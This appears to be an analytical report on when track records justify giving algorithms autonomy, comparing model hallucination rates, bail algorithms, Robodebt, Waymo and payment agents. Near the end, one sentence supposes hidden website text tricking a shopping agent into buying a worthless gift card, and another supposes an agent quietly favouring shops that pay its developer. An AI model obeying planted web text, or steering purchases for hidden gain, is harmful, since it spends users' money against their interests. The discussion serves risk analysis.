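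A high hallucination rate doesn't always mean many wrong answers, since a model that answers almost every question correctly has few left to get wrong. The firm's net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, helps to show how many answers were wrong. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the firm's results page, with 68% right, and a net score of 46, so it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. Combined with its hallucination rate, this implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable was therefore wrong on about 24% of the questions it answered fully, and Carbon on about 7%.

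Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true for a researcher who checks every answer anyway. It is unlikely to be true for a patient asking whether two drugs are safe together. (The questions are deliberately hard, so both models would make fewer mistakes in everyday use.)

Another way to test reliability is to ask a model the same question several times. On a test that uses questions about real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra got 62.5% of the questions right on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its accuracy on a single attempt could be as low as 62.5%, if it always got the other questions wrong, or as high as 92.5%, if it got each of them right four times out of five. The figure for all five attempts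 is more relevant to a company that runs the same analysis every week.

### When evidence expires

Strictly, a clean record counts only for the version of the system that produced it, so the count of cases starts again from zero when a company replaces the model. If the company does this every two months and the service handles 5,000 cases in between, no version's record can show a failure rate below 0.06% (3/5,000), even if the service has run for ten years.

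After a minor update, the company doesn't need to start collecting evidence from zero. It can run the new version on old cases, and if the results don't differ, much of the earlier evidence still counts. But updates to language models can be large. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that on an earlier version of the knowledge test, the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. This was an improvement, but it also meant that what people had learned about when to doubt the old model was a poor guide to the new one.

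Evidence of reliability can also stop applying even though the software hasn't changed. Suppose a program fails for 0.1% of patients under 65 and 1% of older ones. In a clinic where a tenth of patients are over 65, it fails in 0.19% of cases. If the clinic starts to serve a retirement town and 60% of its patients are over 65, the failure rate more than triples to 0.64%. Martyn Thomas (2016) made the same point about cars in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to other engineers discussing how many miles a driverless fleet would need. He wrote that a comparison with human drivers is valid only "under the same range and frequency of conditions".

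Markets change faster than clinics, partly because other traders respond to successful programs. A strategy that exploits a pattern in prices can stop working once enough competitors notice the pattern, so even a long track record may come from market conditions that no longer exist.

Monitoring can reveal that earlier evidence of a system's reliability no longer applies, but often slowly. Suppose an update raises the rate of harmful mistakes from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 200, in a service that handles 1,000 cases a month. If doctors review 5% of cases, they see 50 a month. By the rule of three, they need to review about 600 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of these mistakes, and that takes a year. By then the service will have made about 60. It would be safer to review every case for a while after each update and then reduce the reviews again.

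### Comparing the algorithm with the alternative

Waiting for better evidence can also do harm, because the people who would have used the algorithm must rely on something else. They may get a tired clinician at the end of a shift, or no adviser at all. A sensible test is therefore to delegate a decision when the algorithm's expected harm is lower than that of the realistic alternative, where

expected harm = sum of (probability of each kind of mistake × harm it does)

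The invented figures below compare an AI with a busy clinician over 10,000 prescription renewals. The last two columns give the total harm, in units of one minor mistake, under two assumptions about how bad a serious mistake is.

| | Minor mistakes | Serious mistakes | Harm if one serious = 100 minor | Harm if one serious = 300 minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 300 | 4 | 700 | 1,500 |
| Busy clinician | 500 | 3 | 800 | 1,400 |

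The AI makes far fewer mistakes, but whether it does less harm depends on how much worse the serious ones are. The figures would also be hard to establish. To tell a rate of 4 in 10,000 from a rate of 3 in 10,000, researchers would need about 190,000 renewals of each kind, and would still have only a 50% chance of a clear result.

The choice is much easier for a patient who has no doctor. Suppose that one in 20 patients who run out of pills suffers harm equal to ten minor mistakes. Over 10,000 such patients, the harm equals 5,000 minor mistakes, several times the AI's total on either view. The same software can therefore be a good choice for a patient without a doctor and a doubtful one for a patient whose doctor would renew the prescription.

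After a clean record, a failure rate of zero is too optimistic to use in the comparison, and the upper limit is deliberately pessimistic. For somebody who began with no idea of the rate, the average estimate after n clean cases is 1/(n + 2), or about 0.4% after 250. That figure is reasonable if a hospital can stop using the software at the first sign of trouble and undo most of the damage. If the damage would be permanent, the upper limit is safer.

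Expected harm also leaves out whether mistakes happen together. Suppose a country's clinicians harm 10,000 patients a year. An algorithm that replaced them would harm nobody in most years, but would have a one-in-ten chance each year of a faulty update that harmed 100,000 patients within a few weeks. The expected harm is the same, but hospitals could treat 10,000 patients spread over a year, while 100,000 in a few weeks would overwhelm them. Shared software is easier to correct, because one change fixes the fault everywhere, while thousands of clinicians would each have to change their habits. This helps most when a fault causes harm slowly enough for somebody to find it before most of the damage is done.

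The comparison also doesn't account for who is harmed. An algorithm can reduce total harm while making things worse for one group, as the biased algorithm for allocating extra care did for Black patients compared with equally ill white patients. A hospital can guard against this by making the comparison separately for each group, but then it needs enough evidence about each one. If 25 of the 250 patients in a record with no failures have kidney disease, the upper limit on the failure rate for kidney patients is 11%.

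## Whether success in finance and medicine justifies autonomy in other fields

Since at least 2017, writers on government have treated other fields as a model for automating public decisions. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2017) noted that machine learning was changing businesses such as investment banking, and said that algorithms might soon replace some officials' decisions about individuals. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) suggests that governments start where the public already accepts AI and build credibility there before moving into "more sensitive or complex areas". In *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that doctors who decide whom to test for heart attacks and judges who decide whom to jail before trial make similar mistakes, which algorithms can reduce.

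Sunstein's version is the strongest of these because it gives a reason why success in one field should carry over to another. The OECD's version depends on public trust carrying over, which could happen even if the system in the new field were bad.

### Whether people trust these systems

The best evidence that people trust algorithms in finance and medicine is that they use them. Savers have put close to $2 trillion into robo-advice, and hundreds of hospitals have bought software that predicts sepsis. But polls show that most people don't want AI to act without their review, and many don't know when an algorithm is involved in their care. The hospitals and funds that chose the software know they are using it, but they rarely trust an algorithm alone. Trading firms set limits on their programs, and hospitals usually leave the decision to a doctor.

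Trust in one use of AI also doesn't extend automatically to others. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) describes surveys in Germany and the Netherlands in which people considered legal uses of AI especially risky and seldom approved of them. In the OECD's own survey, 43% of people were confident that AI would help governments tailor services to individual needs, but only 35% were confident that it would treat people fairly. If a government earned trust with a helpful tax chatbot and then used AI to detect fraud, the public's trust in the fraud detector would be based on evidence about a different task. By the definition used here, that trust would be unwarranted even if widespread.

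### Whether that trust is warranted

Some of the trust in algorithms in finance and medicine is warranted. Robo-advisers have moved clients into cheaper, more diversified funds, automation has made trading cheaper, and AI-supported breast screening passed a large randomised trial. But a sepsis model missed most cases in one independent test, and Schwab designed a robo-adviser to hold more cash than was good for its clients.

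Other failures come from finance and medicine. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) criticise systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They examined eight such systems in detail and found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in each. Three of the eight decide who gets a loan, life insurance or extra medical care.

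Somebody who accepts all this can still argue that a field doesn't need a perfect record if it finds its failures and limits the damage. This describes share trading fairly well, since exchanges cancel absurd trades and firms bear the losses from their own mistakes. The sepsis model fits much less well, because many organisations kept the first version for years after the critical test. "Finance" and "medicine" are therefore too broad to serve as precedents. Anyone who cites a precedent from either field has to specify the system, what it was allowed to do and which safeguards it had.

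### What the better precedents have in common

Seven features made mistakes easier to find or less harmful in the systems that worked well. A measurable outcome, such as the number of cancers missed, lets researchers check whether the system works, and quick feedback lets them do so before it has harmed many people. A mistake is less serious if it can be reversed or if the losses it can cause are limited. Being able to stop the system limits how many mistakes it makes. Someone who is liable for mistakes has a reason to prevent them, and comparing the algorithm with a known alternative shows whether it is an improvement.

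| | Robo-advice | Trading programs | Mammography (Swedish trial) | Prescription renewal (Utah) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcome | Yes, returns and fees across many clients | Yes, the cost of trading | Yes, cancers found and missed | Partly, doctors' agreement but not patients' health |
| Quick feedback | No, returns take years to judge | Yes, except for small hidden costs | No, a missed cancer may appear long afterwards | Partly, doctors review quickly but harm can be slow |
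| Reversible errors | Mostly, the firm can repay losses | Partly, exchanges can cancel some trades | No, if the error is a missed cancer | Partly, a patient can stop a drug but some harm may remain |
| Bounded losses | Mostly, through diversified funds | Partly, if firms connect their limits | Partly, a radiologist reads every image | Partly, the AI can't start drugs or change doses |
| Means of stopping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
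| Liable party | Yes, the advisory firm | Yes, the firm that sent the order | Partly, the doctor, hospital or manufacturer | Unclear, the company has tried to disclaim liability |
| Known alternative | Partly, investors' own portfolios | Yes, trading before automation | Yes, two radiologists | No, there is little data on ordinary renewals |

None of the four has every feature, and they make up for what they lack in different ways. Because a missed cancer can't be undone, the Swedish researchers tested their procedure on more than 100,000 women and kept a radiologist on every image. Exchanges rely on being able to halt a trading program, since nobody can test it against every possible crash. A system therefore needs strong evidence before its release if its errors are permanent, and safeguards that keep the damage small if the evidence is weak. Approving any system just because it has five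 of the features would be a mistake.

Wang and colleagues identify further differences unrelated to reliability. In their view, a decision needs more justification if a government makes it, if the person can't go elsewhere, if the consequences are severe, or if it imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. For example, a defendant can't choose another court the way a client who dislikes a robo-adviser can close her account.

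### Bail decisions

Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm*, argues that officials' decisions are often not only biased but also noisy, meaning that they vary when they shouldn't. Whether a defendant goes home before trial may depend on which judge is working that day. A fixed algorithm gives the same answer given the same facts. Sunstein acknowledges that it can still be biased if it learned from data that reflect discrimination.

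The best evidence for using algorithms in court comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which tested an algorithm that predicted from a defendant's record and current charge what he would do if released. Comparing the algorithm with judges is hard because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done. The researchers got around this by using the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The algorithm can pick ten of the lenient judges' 90 to jail. Because all 90 were in fact released, the researchers know how the remaining 80 behaved and can compare them with the 80 whom the strict judges released.

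In one simulation, the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. Either way, it could also reduce racial disparities. Sunstein explains part of the gap between judges and the algorithm in *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (Blog of the APA, 2023). Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they treated dangerous people as safe if the charge was minor. They released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%, and police rearrested 62.7% of those released.

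This is strong evidence that judges predict badly, but it doesn't show what happens when a real court adopts an algorithm. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places that use some kind of risk assessment tool. Those tools may be worse than the one in the study. Wang and colleagues describe one developed from 1.5 million cases in 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, so the tool overestimates the danger and courts jail too many people.

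Courts also usually give the score to a judge, who may use it unevenly. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk score lowered the probability of jail for an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4% but raised it for a relatively poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%. In this experiment, leaving the final decision to a person made the outcome less fair.

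Wang and colleagues' deeper objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. They discuss an example from an earlier paper by Kleinberg and several co-authors, in which somebody is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is all the person needs. Bail is different because the decision changes what the defendant does next. Wang and colleagues cite research which found that setting a higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. They also suggest that a court could help people attend their hearings instead of punishing them for a predicted absence.

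However, a judge has to make the same prediction, and jail has much the same effect whoever orders it. If a city is going to jail a certain number of people anyway, choosing them more accurately is an improvement. So the objection is weaker against replacing the judge's prediction with an algorithm's than against treating jail as the only response. Mills (2023) takes a similar middle position in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, accepting most of Sunstein's theory but warning that practical and technical limits could lead to misuse.

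*The benefits and dangers of decision making by algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025) expresses a personal preference for an algorithm over an unknown judge if a loved one faced a bail decision. That preference is reasonable given Kleinberg and colleagues' figures. But courts lack several features that limit harm in finance. A court cannot give a defendant back the weeks he spent in jail, and judges are generally immune from claims for damages. The defendant may also be unable to correct an error in the record that produced his score.

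Courts can't tell when they have jailed someone needlessly before trial, because a defendant in jail can't show that he would have come back. This is a reason to automate some releases before automating any detention. If an algorithm could release low-risk defendants but only a judge could jail anyone, the court would see how everyone the algorithm released behaved. The public would bear some of the risk, so a pilot should begin with defendants facing minor charges.

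### Australia's automated welfare debts

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

A person's benefits depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and wrongly treated the result as her income in every fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. The scheme would calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits, and would treat the total of A$13,000 as hidden income. To avoid the debt, she would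 have to prove otherwise, often with payslips that were years old.

This system applied a fixed rule and predicted nothing, so Wang and colleagues' critique doesn't cover it. Anyone who read the rule could see that it would be wrong for people with irregular work. Simple, readable software therefore doesn't guarantee good decisions if nobody with authority acts on its flaws.

Robodebt seemed to have several of the features that made the better precedents work. The government could refund the money, and officials already had a better method, checking what people had earned each fortnight. The government also received plenty of feedback. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that tribunals rejected income averaging in numerous cases and that oversight agencies held several inquiries. But when a tribunal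 cancelled one person's debt, that did not stop the government from sending letters to everyone else. The government had the power to end the scheme but expected to save money from it. Knight Capital's staff, by contrast, had a strong reason to stop their faulty program because the firm was losing its own money.

In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with legal powers, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023). The commission criticised the former prime minister Scott Morrison for failing to investigate income averaging properly when he was the responsible minister. In a sealed chapter, it recommended referring several people for prosecution. The commission's overview describes the projected savings as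 unreal and lists further costs, including a class action settlement and cancelled debts.

The refunds could not undo all the harm. The commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. An error is reversible only if the person affected can recover from everything it causes, including months of believing they owe money they don't.

Welfare systems that do make predictions can fail in similar ways. Wang and colleagues describe a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of whom had no effective way to challenge incorrect data. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

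### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have much more autonomy than most medical software, and their mistakes can kill. They also have better evidence than almost any system in finance or medicine, at least in the case of Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent. By the end of June 2026, its cars had travelled 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where the cars drive:

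| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The second row implies about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Even allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction would be at least about 85% if the human figure is right. Deaths are too rare to judge separately, since human drivers would have had only about three over the same distance at the national average rate. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes three fatal crashes involving a Waymo car, none of which appeared to be Waymo's fault.

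An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, which is almost the same. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The researchers read each crash report to exclude bumps that a human driver would never have reported to the police. They had to use Waymo's own reports and mileage, so the study is a check on the company's analysis more than on its data.

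Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the criticism that the human drivers used for comparison include people in old cars, so the figures may partly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The relevant alternative for a passenger might be a careful taxi driver in a new car, who would presumably crash less than average. This probably couldn't explain the whole 82% reduction, but it could explain some of it.

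The record also comes from only one company, Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. William Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems crash less than human drivers but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry. A regulator who approved a new company's cars because of Waymo's record would also be arguing from precedent, though within one field rather than across fields.

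Waymo has been able to restrict its cars' driving when they made mistakes, although its repairs have sometimes failed. In April 2026, its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. On 18 May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again while it looked for the cause, and began to lift the restriction on 25 June, after it had started updating the software in 3,871 cars. Knight Capital, by contrast, left its program trading while staff looked for the cause. Waymo could also update every car itself because it owned them all.

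An earlier repair was less successful. Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars in December 2025 after some drove past stopped school buses. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the US, is examining further incidents with school buses that occurred in Austin the following month.

Driverless cars are the strongest of the four cases for autonomy, but that case hardly depends on the success of algorithms in finance and medicine. Waymo's evidence comes from its own cars on public roads.

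### AI agents that make payments

An AI agent that shops for its user is much closer to the financial precedents. Breeden told central bankers in June 2026 that people had so far mainly used such agents for recommendations and then paid themselves. Technology companies, payment systems and shops are now working to automate the payment too, so that a user could tell an agent to book a holiday or refill the fridge.

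Many of the mistakes would be easy to notice and reverse. Someone who receives the wrong shoes finds out within days and can usually return them. A bank could also limit losses with a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the agent's judgement, much as a broker's system rejects orders that are too large. If the bank refuses any purchase above $100 and any total above $300 a month, the agent can't lose more than $3,600 a year.

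Such a cap protects individual users better than the whole system. If a fault in a popular agent cost 5 million people $100 each on the same day, the losses would total $500 million, and banks would have to handle millions of complaints at once. A cap also does nothing about mistakes that users don't notice. An agent might favour shops that pay its developer, and its user would have no more reason to suspect this than Schwab's clients had to suspect the cash in their portfolios.

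The most serious gap is liability. Breeden lists unsettled questions, including how users should authorise an agent to make many transactions, how to settle disputes, and who pays when a transaction is mistaken or fraudulent. If hidden text on a dishonest website tricked an agent into buying a worthless gift card, the user, the bank, the shop and the agent's developer could each blame another. Until the law or payment companies' rules settle who is liable, users have much weaker grounds for trust than the clients of a registered adviser.

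People might also trust these agents because the language models behind them are improving so quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, see AI as a "normal" technology that can still transform society, like electricity or the internet. In the accompanying slides, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't tell people whether a product is useful. A model that scores well on a reasoning test might still buy the wrong ticket once in every 50 attempts. Even a critic who rejects the word "normal", in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts that capability and reliability can differ.

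The same critic also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly in fields where safety matters. That may often be true, but we can't rely on it alone as a safeguard. The first sepsis model spread before outsiders had tested it properly, and a software update is enough to put payment agents on millions of phones.

### The cost of withholding a better system

Refusing autonomy can also harm people. Waymo estimated in an earlier safety update that its cars were preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days while driving about 4 million miles a week. If so, keeping them off the road for a year would lead to about 45 more serious-injury crashes. Jonathan Adkins, head of an association of state highway safety officials, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly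 accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, courts that rely on judges' predictions are jailing many people for no gain in safety.

These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the victims. A pedestrian hit by a human driver doesn't know that a driverless car would have avoided the collision, whereas one hit by a driverless car can be identified and may sue. Regulators who think only about blame will therefore tend to be too cautious.

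But the estimate for Waymo assumes that its rides replace trips in cars with human drivers. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) objects that people may switch from public transport, which is safer, or take trips they would not otherwise have taken. It points out that San Francisco had 2,907 traffic injuries in 2025, slightly more than the 2,896 in 2023. The city's total is weak evidence for or against Waymo's safety benefit, since other drivers cause most of the injuries.

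Waymo's own rates are 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, robotaxis would reduce injuries if more than about 18% of their miles (0.67 / 3.77) replaced miles driven by people, even if the remaining trips would otherwise have carried no risk. That seems likely, although Streetsblog reports that Waymo offered no proof that it was getting people out of their own cars.

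The harm of withholding a system is a reason to act only if there is good evidence that the system is better. Robodebt's supporters could have said that every month of delay cost taxpayers money, but the savings weren't real. Sunstein rightly includes this condition in *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*, where he says that the moral case becomes strong if lives are at stake and "it turns out" that the algorithm reduces noise and bias.

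### What other fields can borrow

Other fields can't rely on the track records of finance and medicine, but they can adopt their methods. One is the staged trial, in which a system is given more freedom as evidence accumulates. Before sending any letters, Robodebt's designers could have tested their rule on a few hundred old cases for which they already had every payslip. Counting the false debts would have revealed the problem within weeks. A payment agent could start by making recommendations, then buy cheap items that are easy to return, and get a higher spending limit only after its users had reported few mistakes.

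Another is a way to stop the system, which works best when somebody sets the conditions for using it in advance. A stock exchange automatically pauses trading after prices fall by 7%. A welfare agency could have a similar rule that suspended all new debts if an outside auditor found more than five false ones in a random sample of 200. Robodebt shows why the auditor, not the agency, should have the power to enforce the rule.

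Outcome monitoring needs a count of successes as well as failures. US regulators require companies to report driverless crashes but not driverless miles, so they may know that a company had ten crashes but not whether it drove a million miles or a hundred million. Requiring both would cost little. Courts also lack data they need, because they can't observe how the people they jail would have behaved if released. They could learn part of this by randomly assigning borderline defendants to different kinds of help, such as reminders or transport to court, and comparing how many attend.

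Medical regulators also require companies to produce evidence before selling a risky new device. Wang and colleagues want the same rule for algorithms that make decisions about people's futures, and provide 27 questions for developers to answer. They argue that critics currently have to prove each new system is harmful, usually after it has begun to affect people. Their proposal would delay some good systems, so it makes most sense where the person can't refuse the decision and nobody can reverse its effects. For a shopping agent with a $100 limit, a working refund process may be enough.
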